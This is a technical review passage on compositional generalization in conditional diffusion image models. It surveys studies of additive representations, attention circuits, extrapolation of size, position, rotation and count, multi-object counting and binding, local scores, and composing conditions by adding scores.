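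A model may need a particular internal code to combine concepts even if that code is not enough on its own. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that such a requirement holds for models that recognize images. They assume that linear classifiers trained on any valid selection of combinations classify all the others correctly and assign the same probabilities whichever selection they were trained on. For concepts with two values each, the internal code must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and the directions in which different concepts vary must be orthogonal. The selections covered by the proof include a combination and all its neighbors at distance 1, the design that Okawa and colleagues used for their cube.

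The assumption of equal probabilities is strong, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealization. They found partly additive codes in CLIP and other large recognition models, and models with more additive codes generalized better. The proof doesn't apply directly to image generators, because it relies on a linear classifier applied to the code. A generator has to turn the code into pixels, and the 2025 decoders failed at that step.

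Some networks do develop factorized codes without being given separate inputs. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), each symbol in a sequence was a hidden combination of symbols from five independent alphabets. The transformers learned to store the five parts in nearly orthogonal subspaces, even when they had enough room for a coupled code. This makes a general preference for factorized codes more plausible, although these transformers predicted symbols and didn't generate images.

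Other kinds of structure could also support composition. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proves that a model achieves a precisely defined form of composition if and only if its conditional scores are local. Roughly, this means that the score for each part of the image depends only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the condition. On this account, the network needs to separate concepts when it computes the score, but it need not represent them as orthogonal directions in one layer.

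### Circuits in diffusion transformers

Another way to study a model's internals is to trace how it uses the condition. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained transformers from scratch on scenes with two colored shapes and prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Small components called *attention heads* determine how much information each image patch receives from each word of the prompt.

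In one version, every word had a fixed random vector and a marker for its place in the sentence. The largest model used two main attention heads in sequence. A head in the second layer combined the relation words with each patch's position to mark the part of the canvas where the first object should go. A head in the fourth layer then passed the shape word to the marked patches.

Wang and colleagues checked this by switching off parts of the circuit. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words cut spatial-relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's access to the object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. They also fed the first head's output directly into the second head, and marked patches then attended to the word "square". These interventions are stronger evidence than the geometry of a layer because they show that the network uses the information.

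The model used a different circuit with the text encoder T5, which mixes information across the sentence. Hiding the relation words made little difference, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes and relations by 50%, because T5 had already put the relation into the vector for that word. A sum of four vectors, for the relation, the first shape, the second shape and the second color, accounted for 73% of that vector's variation. Replacing the relation vector with a stronger one for another relation moved the objects to match and left their shapes and colors unchanged.

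This code is therefore largely additive, and the model uses it, but a small change in wording can disrupt it. Adding "the" before the second object reduced relation accuracy from 81% to 50% with T5, while the model with random word vectors stayed at about 85%. The extra word changed T5's vector for the shape, and the image model responded as if the prompt had specified a different relation.

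## Values between and beyond those seen in training

Most of the experiments so far withheld combinations of familiar values. To test unseen values, Sethi and colleagues trained separate diffusion transformers in the Visual Generative Lab on size, position, rotation and count. Each network trained on 10,000 images and received its concept's value as a number.

### Four concepts, one at a time

| Concept | Trained values | Values tested outside the range | Accuracy between trained values | Accuracy outside the range |
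|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radii of 5 to 20 pixels, 1 pixel apart | 1–4 and 21–30 pixels | 96.8 ± 0.7% | 51.5 ± 7.5% |
| Position | 32 by 32 grid, up to 18 pixels from the center on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels beyond the grid | 97.4 ± 3.2% | 29.7 ± 16.8% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315°, 1° apart | 0°–44° and 316°–359° | 100 ± 0% | 68.0 ± 28.9% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | – | 52.5 ± 34.5% |

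The ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds, or ten for rotation. Every network drew its trained values perfectly.

The networks failed beyond a fairly sharp size limit. All three drew at least half of their circles correctly up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27 upward, where the circles began to look square. At the lower end, they succeeded at 3 pixels and failed at 1. These limits moved with the training range, so the canvas doesn't set them. A network trained on radii from 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32.

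Position accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels beyond the grid to 11% at 5.8. At the farthest positions, the networks drew the circle closer to the trained area than requested, sometimes with a stray fragment beside it. Count accuracy differed widely between seeds, which the average doesn't show. One of the three networks failed on every new number except zero.

Scores outside the training range aren't comparable across concepts, because some tests go much farther beyond it than others. For values outside the range by no more than a sixth of its width, size accuracy was 100% on every seed, compared with 68.0% for rotation and 29.7% for position. By that measure size extrapolates best, and its average of 51.5% is low because the test continues up to a radius of 30.

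### What copying the nearest value would score

Always drawing the nearest trained value scores only 7.1% for size outside the range, because a copy passes for just one of the 14 radii (radius 21). This rule scores 11.2% for rotation (10 of 89 test angles) and zero for position and count.

The networks beat the rule on all four concepts, so their drawings keep changing in the right direction past the edge of the training data. This doesn't show that they learned the concepts, because a network that continues the trend for 4 pixels and then breaks down also beats the rule easily, which is roughly what happened with size.

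Copying the nearest trained value is a much harder rule to beat between trained values. Each test radius is half a pixel from a trained one, which exceeds the tolerance only for circles with a radius below about 9 pixels. The 96.8% score is therefore evidence of interpolation for small circles but little evidence of it for large ones. Copying always passes for position and rotation, so the high scores there aren't evidence of interpolation.

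Networks trained on sparser angles provide a better test. When training angles are 30° apart, each midpoint is 15° from the nearest training angle, so copying that angle would give an error of 15°. Three such networks, each trained on a different range, interpolated, though not always precisely, with mean errors of 2.6°, 3.1° and 10.6°.

### Rotation and the missing part of the circle

The ten rotation networks performed almost identically inside the training range, with mean errors close to 0.3°. Outside it, four networks drew nearly every angle correctly, three had mean errors of 8° to 15°, and three failed near 0°, where they drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. The average score was 68%, but no network scored between 64% and 99%.

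Rotation was the only concept for which some networks got every value outside the range right. The input may help. These networks receive an angle $\theta$ as

$$(\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta),$$

which is the same for 0° and 360°. The untrained angles then form a gap of 90° with training data on both sides, and the farthest of them, 0°, is 45° from a trained angle. If the input were the plain number of degrees, 1° and 359° would lie at opposite ends of the scale even though the arrows look nearly the same.

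The task still involves some extrapolation. In training, $\cos\theta$ runs from −1 to 0.71, while 0° requires a value of 1. This may be why the failures concentrate at 0°.

The evidence for the periodic input is indirect. Two other ways of encoding the angle, neither fully periodic, scored 26.6% and 38.1%. But the same encodings also did badly on size, which has no period, so the lack of full periodicity may not explain their poor results on angle. A U-Net with the periodic input scored 11.2%, the same as copying. Feeding the plain angle through the same kind of layer would be a cleaner comparison.

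The density of the training angles also matters. For ranges starting at 45°, widening the step between angles from 1° to 30° reduced accuracy outside the range from 68.0% to 14.7%, although the 14.7% figure comes from a single network and a slightly narrower range.

### Narrow gaps and wide gaps

Liang and colleagues concluded from their stripe experiments that diffusion models interpolate poorly. This seems to contradict the 97.4% for position, but the two studies tested very different gaps.

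| | Visual Generative Lab | Crossing stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas width | 64 pixels | 32 pixels |
| Gap between trained positions | 1.16 pixels | About 6 pixels |
| Gap as a share of the canvas | 1.8% | 19% |
| Tolerance | 2 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Share of the gap where copying passes | All of it | About a third |

The stripe gap is about ten times as wide relative to the canvas, and the scoring allows fewer pixels of error. Accuracy on stripes also fell gradually as the gap widened, so the results are consistent with each other if networks interpolate only over short distances.

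A theorem in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (2025) suggests why distance matters. Suppose a network fits every trained condition $z_i$ exactly and otherwise changes as smoothly as possible with the condition. Its denoising direction $v$ for a noisy image $x$ at an unseen condition $z$ is then a weighted sum of the directions it learned:

$$v(x,z)=\sum_i p_i(z)\,v(x,z_i).$$

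With only two trained conditions, the weights $p_i$ change linearly from one to the other. Early in sampling, when noise hides the image details, blending the conditions this way moves the sample toward roughly an average of the training images.

For stripes, that average is useful only if the gap is small. Two equal stripes with the profile $e^{-(u-x)^2/4\sigma^2}$ merge into a single peak halfway between them only if they are at most $2\sqrt2\,\sigma$ apart, which is 2.8 pixels at the width used in the experiment ($\sigma=1$). Across a gap of 6 pixels, the average is two faint stripes with a lighter band between them, where the new stripe should be. Real networks needn't follow the smoothest fit, so this calculation illustrates the difficulty but does not derive the result.

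Other differences may contribute. Liang and colleagues used a U-Net and fixed encodings of position, while the Visual Generative Lab used a transformer with a learned linear layer. Removing a 12-pixel-wide band from the lab's grid of positions would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the network.

Models can sometimes fill wide gaps between training values. Four of the ten rotation networks bridged a 90° gap, and *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) reports that diffusion models trained only on portraits at the extremes of an attribute, such as smiling, still produced intermediate faces under guidance. The gap between faces may be easier to fill because the average of a smiling and an unsmiling mouth resembles a slight smile more closely than the average of two distant stripes resembles a stripe midway between them.

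### Changing the network

Sethi and colleagues changed one part of their standard design at a time to test whether the design caused the limits. The table gives mean accuracy outside the training range.

| Design | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: linear embedding, transformer, pixels | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Sinusoidal embedding | 7.1% | 26.6% | 20.4% |
| Rotary embedding | 9.9% | 38.1% | 36.3% |
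| Condition rescales activations in every block | 31.0% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Compressed latent codes instead of pixels | 7.1% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| U-Net of the same size | 21.2% | 11.2% | 79.6% |
| Transformer with about 14 times the parameters | 44.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |

The embedding, which turns the requested value into a vector, had one of the largest effects. A linear embedding first multiplies the value by learned weights, so going from 20 to 21 pixels changes the result in the same direction as going from 19 to 20. A sinusoidal embedding uses sines and cosines of the value at 128 frequencies. For size, the fastest of these repeat about every 6 pixels and the slowest hardly change over the whole range, so a radius of 25 produces a combination of numbers that the network never received in training. Rotary embeddings rotate a learned vector by the same set of frequencies. When Sethi and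 colleagues supplied the values as sentences encoded by CLIP, accuracy outside the training range dropped to 0% for size and 8.4% for rotation.

None of the changes helped with every concept. Letting the condition rescale the network's activations, instead of placing it in the sequence with the image patches, raised accuracy on position from 29.7% to 61.5% but lowered it on size and rotation. The U-Net did best on count and worst on rotation. Flow matching, which trains the network to predict the difference between the clean image and the static instead of the static alone, lowered average accuracy on all four concepts.

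The latent model may have done poorly partly because it processed only 16 patches, while the pixel model processed 1,024. Dividing the same latent code into 64 patches raised size accuracy from 7.1% to 36.1%, but rotation accuracy did not improve (21.2% with 16 patches, 18.5% with 64).

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps, changed accuracy outside the training range by no more than the variation between seeds. The extra images showed the same values, so they added no information about larger circles or distant positions. Classifier-free guidance moved the upper limit for size by only two pixels, and strong guidance made both interpolation and extrapolation worse.

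The larger transformer improved average accuracy on position and count, but results varied enough between seeds that the gains could be chance. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that larger networks and more data did not improve object counts on a synthetic dataset and sometimes made them worse. It traces the problem to the starting noise, which influences the layout more than the requested number does.

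The form of the condition can matter more for count. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, U-Nets trained on scenes with one to three objects received the location of every object. When a grid over the image marked the locations, the network could at least sometimes draw up to seven objects correctly. When it received the same locations as a list of coordinates, it could draw no more than three correctly. Forcing each part of the image to depend only on nearby pixels and nearby locations raised the limit to nine for the network that received the list. These networks had an easier task than those in the Visual Generative Lab because they received each object's location and didn't have to turn a number into a layout.

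Accuracy inside the trained range poorly predicts these differences. Across designs and seeds, it correlated only weakly with extrapolation for size and position. For rotation, every design scored 100% between trained angles, so accuracy there could not distinguish the designs.

### One value out of range

A request can put one concept outside the trained range while the others stay within it. If the network handled each concept separately, only the out-of-range one should be generated less accurately. Sethi and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the combinations of size, position, shape and color. The trained radii ran from 6 to 14 pixels, and the horizontal positions from −14 to 7. The researchers then requested radii of 16 or 18, a horizontal position of 14, or both.

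| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combination, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Both out of range | 50.5% | 0% | 19.2% | 100% |

When asked for an unfamiliar size, the model got only the size wrong. An unfamiliar position made the position and shape less accurate and, to a lesser extent, the size, while the color stayed correct. These results come from a single training run, but two networks trained without color showed the same pattern, with shape accuracy falling to 20.4% and 59.9%.

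The results were similar for networks trained on pairs of concepts. When position was outside its training range, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 8.9% for size, 54.4% for rotation and 33.0% for shape, but stayed at 99.9% for color. Accuracy for position remained at 100% when size or rotation was out of range.

The way a network fails may explain the asymmetry. The network trained on position and rotation drew nearly every arrow at the closest trained angle when given an unfamiliar one, but the arrows were intact and in the right place. The four-concept network drew a malformed object in 65% of the images when given an unfamiliar position. A malformed object has no correct shape and often covers the wrong area, so one failure counts against several concepts, though its color is still easy to measure. The network may therefore only be unable to assemble an object in a place where it has never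 had to draw one, rather than storing position together with shape and size.

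## Scenes with several objects

Most of the images so far contained a single object, so a list of concept values was enough to describe them. With two objects, the description also has to specify which color belongs to which shape, because a red cube beside a blue sphere has the same colors and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. A model therefore has to bind each color to the right object. It also has to draw the right number of objects, and an object's position can now be relative to another object.

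### Three tasks in MOSAIC

Jeong and colleagues built MOSAIC, which generates rendered scenes, to study these demands separately. The camera points straight down and the objects never overlap.

| Task | Scene | What the condition specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Color binding | One sphere and one cube | The color of each, from ten colors |
| Relations | A brown sphere and a second sphere | The direction from the brown sphere to the other, from ten ranges of 18° |
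| Counting | One to ten identical spheres | The number of spheres |

The researchers trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers, each with about 90 million parameters, on compressed latent codes. The datasets had 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images and were either balanced or skewed. In the skewed sets, the most common value had 7.5 times as many images as the rarest, a pattern modeled on how often number words appear in web captions. For each run, they report the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

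Color binding and relations stayed above 90% at every dataset size, with either type of network and with skewed data. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, much worse with 10,000 and 50,000, and good again with 100,000 (96% for the standard model on balanced data).

The good result with 2,000 images comes from copying training images. Jeong and colleagues count a generated image as memorized if its pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By this measure, nearly all the generated images were memorized at the smallest dataset size. A model that copies a picture of seven spheres gets the count right even if it has learned nothing about numbers. Copying may also explain the high scores for color binding and relations at that size.

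With 10,000 images, the models could no longer memorize the whole set but had not yet learned to generalize. The number of possible layouts helps explain why this affects counting most. If the canvas is divided into 25 cells that each hold at most one sphere, a single sphere can be in 25 places, but ten spheres have about 3.3 million arrangements. A balanced set of 10,000 images has 1,000 for each count. That is enough to show a single sphere in every cell about 40 times, but it covers less than one in 3,000 of the arrangements of ten spheres.

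Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of crowded scenes by putting up to ten objects into the color binding and relation tasks as well. They duplicated the spheres and cubes for color binding and added blue spheres as distractors for relations. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell on both tasks, though less than on counting. Crowding therefore explains part of the difficulty of counting, but counting seems harder even when scenes have a similar number of objects.

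They conclude that the complexity of the scene matters more than imbalance in the data. This conclusion is convincing for the imbalance they tested, but web data can be more skewed. In their search of captions from LAION-2B, a large web dataset, "in front of" appeared more than ten times as often as "left of". Their skewed sets also changed only how often each value appeared, but Chang and colleagues found larger effects when they skewed which objects appeared in which positions.

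A simpler layout made counting much easier. In this version, each sphere stays inside one of ten fixed sectors arranged in a circle, with some random variation within the sector. The improvement also appeared in scenes of cars on textured backgrounds, with larger images and a model of about 200 million parameters:

| Training images | Cars anywhere | Cars in fixed sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
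| 100,000 | 87.2% | 99.8% |

Jeong and colleagues take this as evidence that models need built-in knowledge of spatial structure, but the fixed sectors also remove most of the counting. One object always occupies the first sector, two objects the first and second, and so on. So the model only has to learn ten layouts, and the seventh sector contains an object exactly when the requested number is at least seven. A fairer test of the layout would let three objects, for example, occupy any three sectors.

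### Why counting gets worse during training

With 10,000 training images, the U-Net counted most accurately after 2,000 steps. At that point it always drew a single sphere correctly but drew ten spheres correctly only 44% of the time. By step 20,000 it generally drew too few spheres, and accuracy had fallen first for the larger counts. The images stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling. The U-Net's accuracy also peaked early with 50,000 images, while the transformer's did so only with 10,000.

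Jeong and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the training objective and the task. Their validation curves suggest that much of the problem is ordinary overfitting. The loss on new images rose during training for every dataset size except 100,000, so the model got worse at denoising unfamiliar scenes as well as at counting.

With 2,000 training images, overfitting does not hurt the count, because the model ends up copying whole scenes. With 10,000, the generated images with few spheres were closest to training images at the end of training, while those with many spheres remained far from any. Even with 50,000, nearly all the outputs that were unusually close to a training image had fewer than five spheres. The model seems to memorize scenes with few spheres first, which may pull its output for larger numbers toward them, although no experiment tests this directly.

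The researchers tested some other explanations. Smaller and larger models had the same problem. With 10,000 images, the embeddings of the ten numbers became hard to tell apart during training, which could have made the model confuse the numbers. But accuracy still collapsed when the embedding layers were trained to classify the numbers, even when this was done in advance and the layers were then frozen, so merged embeddings can't be the whole cause. Varying the shape, size and color of the objects lowered accuracy further and did not prevent the decline.

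This decline differs from the swing-by, in which progress on an unseen combination reverses even with unlimited data. Here every number appears in training, and the decline disappears when the dataset is large enough. Longer training is therefore not a good remedy. Late in training, accuracy with 10,000 images did recover a little, but Jeong and colleagues attribute that to memorization.

### Withholding diagonals

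The ten-by-ten grid for testing held-out combinations needs two concepts. Color binding already has two, the color of the sphere and the color of the cube. For the other tasks, the study added a second concept, the color of the counted spheres or of the second sphere, and both concepts had to be correct in the image. The study withheld 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 of the grid's ten diagonals, which leaves coverage of 100%, 90%, 70%, 50% or 20%.

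Accuracy on held-out combinations fell on every task as the researchers withheld more diagonals, least for color binding and most for relations. Larger datasets raised accuracy but did not prevent the decline. On the training combinations, color binding and relations stayed accurate throughout, so the models had learned the individual values well, but counting was less reliable.

With eight diagonals withheld, each value is still paired with two values of the other concept, and the 20 remaining combinations link all the values of both concepts. But the U-Nets failed badly on counting and relations at this level, which is further evidence that linking all the values does not guarantee generalization.

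The transformers' errors differed between tasks. With half of the combinations withheld and 100,000 training images, wrong colors were usually similar to the correct ones, such as red or blue instead of purple. Wrong counts were typically off by one, while errors in direction were spread widely over the circle. Jeong and colleagues therefore rank color binding as the easiest to recombine, followed by counting and then relations. The near misses suggest that the models had partly learned colors and numbers. A score that treats all errors as equal would hide this partial learning.

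The ranking may also reflect which combinations are missing. The researchers always removed neighboring diagonals, in the same order. With five removed, the missing combinations form large blocks:

| Task | What the model never sees with five diagonals withheld |
|---|---|
| Counting | Purple spheres in groups of one to five, or black spheres in groups of six to ten |
| Relations | A sphere of a given color in five neighboring directions, or half of the circle |
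| Color binding | A sphere of a given color with five of the ten cube colors |

To draw eight black spheres, a model has to draw more black spheres than any training image contains. For relations, it has to produce a color in the middle of a wide gap in the training combinations. The color list for color binding is not ordered by similarity, so a red sphere never appears with a yellow cube but does appear with an orange one. Color binding could be easier partly because the colors seen in training are closer to the withheld ones. Withholding random combinations, with the same number of partners for each value, would show how much the ranking depends on the arrangement of the gaps.

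The first diagonal has a similar problem for color binding, because it contains every scene in which the sphere and the cube have the same color. A model trained without this diagonal never sees a sphere and a cube of the same color, but is tested on drawing them.

The same applies to a more varied version of the experiment, in which each scene contains two objects from a list of ten that includes a bicycle, a dog and a laptop. The camera distance varies, and one object often partly hides the other. Accuracy stayed high on pairs from training and dropped quickly on new pairs as the researchers withheld more of them. The models often drew only one of the two objects or a wrong second object. Since the first diagonal contains all pairs of identical objects, a model asked for two laptops has never seen two of the same object in one picture. That may explain some of the images with only one laptop,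 but it can't explain failures on pairs of different objects.

Other changes to the setup did not remove the decline. Replacing the one-hot vectors with CLIP text embeddings gave similar results. Fixed sectors somewhat improved the accuracy of numbers and directions, but color accuracy got worse once about half of the combinations were missing. Overall accuracy was about the same as with free positions.

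### Drawing more objects than training showed

In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Arwen Bradley compared U-Nets trained on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple solid objects, using 500,000 images for each number of objects. Bradley then requested objects at more locations than any training scene had. The U-Net trained on scenes with at most three objects drew up to seven.

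The networks differed in how they received the locations. The first type got a 16 by 16 grid laid over the image, with every object marked in its cell. The second got the same grid with only one randomly chosen object marked. The third got a list of coordinates in random order. For the second and third types, Bradley also trained versions that process the image in small patches. The table shows the largest number of objects each network could draw at least some of the time.

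| Condition | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all locations | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, patches | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all locations, patches | – | 9 | – |

These limits are generous, because a network passes at $K$ objects if it reaches $K$ in half of its images and at least $K-2$ in 90% of them. With seven locations, the fully marked grid produced exactly seven objects in 79% of 1,024 images. With nine, the patch version of the partly marked grid produced exactly nine in only 34%, and ten in another 31%. For the patch version of the list, 43% of the images had nine or more objects, which is below the stated threshold of half. The large differences between networks remain even if some limits are one or two too high.

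Adding more objects to the training scenes also improved results on the fully marked grid. Bradley suggests that a network trained on scenes of up to three objects may learn to draw clusters of three and then combine them.

### Local conditional scores

Bradley attributes the differences to how local each network's score is. When the network is conditioned on object locations, a *local conditional score* near one requested object depends only on nearby pixels and that object's location.

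This idea extends earlier work on models without such detailed conditions. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared trained diffusion models with the theoretically optimal denoisers for the same training data. They found that different network architectures share a bias toward local denoising and proposed that this bias lets the models generalize.

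To see why locality could help with extra objects, suppose that each condition $c_j$ controls its own region $M_j$ of the image and that the regions don't overlap. If the regions are also independent, the probability of an image is a product:

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_K)=p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{j=1}^{K}p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j),$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of the image that no condition controls. Diffusion adds independent noise to every pixel, so the noisy image has the same product form at every noise level. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a pixel $i$ in region $M_j$, only one term of the sum contains that pixel, so the score is

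$$\nabla_{x_i}\log p_t(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_K)=\nabla_{x_i}\log p_t(x_{M_j}\mid c_j).$$

Conversely, if the score in one region never depends on the pixels or conditions of another, the log-density must be a sum of separate terms, and the probability must be a product. A network with such a score, trained on images with at most three objects, can draw seven because each region looks like part of a training image and the computation doesn't depend on the total number of objects.

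Real scenes satisfy the assumption only approximately, since objects cast shadows and hide one another. Bradley proves that the approximation improves as noise increases. This is useful because the high-noise steps determine how many objects there are and where they go.

To check whether the trained networks work this way, Bradley removed one location at a time from the condition and measured how much the predicted clean image changed at each requested location. Let $I_{k,k'}$ be the change at location $k'$ after removing location $k$. The locality of the network is then

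$$\frac{\sum_k I_{k,k}}{\sum_k\sum_{k'} I_{k,k'}}.$$

With four locations, the locality score is 1 if each request affects only its own location and 0.25 if it affects all four equally. At high noise, the network with the fully marked grid responded locally, while the other two standard networks did not. Across several networks and stages of training, networks with higher locality also generalized further beyond the number of objects they were trained on.

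That is only a correlation, but the patch versions test whether the relationship is causal. They divide the image into 16 by 16 cells and denoise each cell using only a patch of 5 by 5 cells around it, the locations inside that patch and the patch's position. They train on the same scenes and labels as the standard networks. With one object marked and up to three per scene, this raised the limit from two objects to nine. Even after training on single objects, the limit rose from one to five, though some objects merged. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole image, the failure returned, so the other changes to the network are unlikely to explain the improvement.

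This shows that forcing the score to be local can produce the ability. It is weaker evidence that the standard network with the fully marked grid succeeds for the same reason, since nobody has removed locality from that network while keeping everything else fixed. Despite its local score, the patch version of the list often misplaced objects, even when there were three or fewer.

### Do the locations make the task too easy?

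Jeong and colleagues object that conditioning on explicit locations makes Bradley's task less comparable to ordinary image generation. They are right about counting, and the difference also limits Bradley's explanation. A request for "seven spheres" doesn't specify where the spheres go. Whether another sphere should go in one corner depends on how many are in the rest of the image, which a strictly local score cannot take into account.

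But the list gives the same locations as the fully marked grid and led to much lower limits, so the form of the condition and how the network uses it must matter too.

Bradley also trained networks on conditions that list how many objects of each color to draw, without locations. When given a condition for seven objects, each a different color, a network trained on up to five drew all seven in 16 of 64 images and six in another 42, so 91% of the images had more objects than any training scene. The limit of seven relies on a lower threshold of 25%, and a network trained on up to three objects reached only four. Still, this is evidence that a model can draw more objects than it saw in training without being given their locations. The list of colors does give each object its own entry, unlike a single number.

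The studies are also hard to compare because they used different amounts of data. The color network was trained on 2.5 million images, while the largest MOSAIC set had 100,000. To isolate the effect of the locations, researchers could train the same network on the same MOSAIC scenes twice, once conditioned on the number of spheres and once on a grid of their locations, and then test whether each version can generate more spheres than the training scenes contained.

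## Combining conditions by adding scores

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave a network the condition for an unseen combination and checked what it generated. Another approach uses only conditions from training. At every denoising step, the sampler runs the network once for "blue" and once for "small", then adds the two predictions.

### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Suppose the conditions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are independent given the image. That is, for anyone who can already see the image $x$, learning its color adds nothing about its size. Then

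$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\ \propto\ p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(c_i\mid x).$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(c_i\mid x)=p(x\mid c_i)\,p(c_i)/p(x)$. The factor $p(c_i)$ doesn't depend on the image, so

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\ \propto\ p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{p(x)}.$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating turns the product into a sum of scores:

$$s(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)=s(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x\mid c_i)-s(x)\big].$$

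Here $s(x)$ is the unconditional score, and each bracket is the change that one condition makes to it. The predicted noise is a fixed negative multiple of the score, so the sampler can add noise predictions in the same way.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, brought this rule to diffusion models and gave each bracket an adjustable weight. With a single condition it becomes classifier-free guidance:

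$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trains one network to make both conditional and unconditional predictions, with a null token $\varnothing$ replacing the condition for the unconditional ones. A weight of $w=1$ gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger weight strengthens the condition's effect.

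Before diffusion models, researchers composed images by multiplying simple energy-based models together. These models learn an unnormalized density and are hard to train. Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 30,000 rendered scenes of one to five objects, and labeled each scene with the location of only one object. When they added the scores for three locations, accuracy was 24.02% higher than with the best alternative they tested.

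### Noise and multiplication do not commute

The derivation applies to clean images, but a diffusion sampler needs the score at every noise level. In a noisy image, a faint blue tint could come from a large pale circle or a small vivid one. Knowing the size then changes the probability of each color, so the two conditions are no longer independent given the image.

Gaussians show when this matters. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$, the score is $-x/v$, so adding scores means adding precisions, $1/v$. Take two conditions whose variances along two axes are $(10,1)$ and $(1,10)$, and a background with variances $(10,10)$ in the role of $p(x)$. On the first axis the combined precision is $\tfrac1{10}+1-\tfrac1{10}=1$, and the second axis gives the same result, so the target has variances $(1,1)$. If noise of variance $\tau$ is now added to every distribution, the sum on the first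 axis becomes

$$\frac1{10+\tau}+\frac1{1+\tau}-\frac1{10+\tau}=\frac1{1+\tau}.$$

That equals the precision of the noised target. The sum is correct at every noise level because each condition differs from the background on only one axis, and the other terms cancel.

Now let both conditions act on the same axis, each with variance 2, against a background of variance 10. The combined precision is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac1{10}=0.9$, so the target variance is 1.11. After adding noise of variance 1, the summed scores have precision

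$$\frac13+\frac13-\frac1{11}=0.576,$$

whereas the noised target has precision $1/2.11=0.474$. The summed score therefore pulls samples toward the center too strongly. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* derives where a deterministic sampler ends up in such cases. The final variance is $2\times2/10=0.4$ instead of 1.11, even though every score is exact.

In general, noising replaces a density with a local average, and the product of two averages is usually different from the average of the product. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) identified this problem and proposed a better sampler. At each noise level, the sampler takes several Langevin steps, which are small moves along the summed score with fresh noise added, before lowering the noise. In the example with noise variance 1, these steps bring the samples close to a Gaussian of variance 1.74, which is still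 not the noised target. But as the noise goes to zero, the summed score becomes exact and the samples converge to the right distribution. The extra steps require more runs of the network.

Du and colleagues also trained networks that output an energy, whose gradient is the score. The sampler can then compare the probabilities of two images and reject bad moves. They concluded that the sampler, not the model, caused the failures of score addition they had studied.

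### What to subtract

A better sampler can't help if the formula describes the wrong distribution. Suppose one condition always produces a single object at the lower left, and another always produces a single object at the upper right. Neither produces two objects, so the product of their densities is zero for every image with both. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out that Bayes' rule therefore can't justify any image outside the distributions being combined.

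They propose a different definition of success. For each source distribution $p_i$, a chosen function $\Pi_i$ extracts the aspect of the image to keep. A distribution $\hat p$ is a *projective composition* if, for every $i$, $\Pi_i(x)$ has the same distribution when $x$ comes from $\hat p$ as when it comes from $p_i$. To get a small blue circle from images of large blue circles and images of small red ones, one function could extract color from the first source and the other could extract size from the second. The definition allows images that no source produces, but it doesn't guarantee that a projective composition exists or is unique.

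Bradley and colleagues then prove a sufficient condition for score addition to achieve this. They replace the unconditional distribution with a background $p_b$ of the researcher's choice:

$$\hat p(x)\ \propto\ p_b(x)\prod_i\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}.$$

The pixels must divide into separate regions that are independent under the background. Each $p_i$ may change only its own region, independently of the rest, and must match the background everywhere else. Within region $i$, all the other sources then cancel against the background, as in the example with two axes. The ordinary diffusion sampler is then exact and needs no Langevin steps.

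The choice of background made a large difference when they tried to compose up to nine objects in rendered scenes:

| Images for each condition | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a given location | Empty scenes | Works for several objects, then gets worse |
| One object at a given location | One object at a random location | Fails, often with no objects at all |
| One object at a given location and up to four elsewhere | One to five objects at random locations | Works for more than five objects, with flaws at high numbers |

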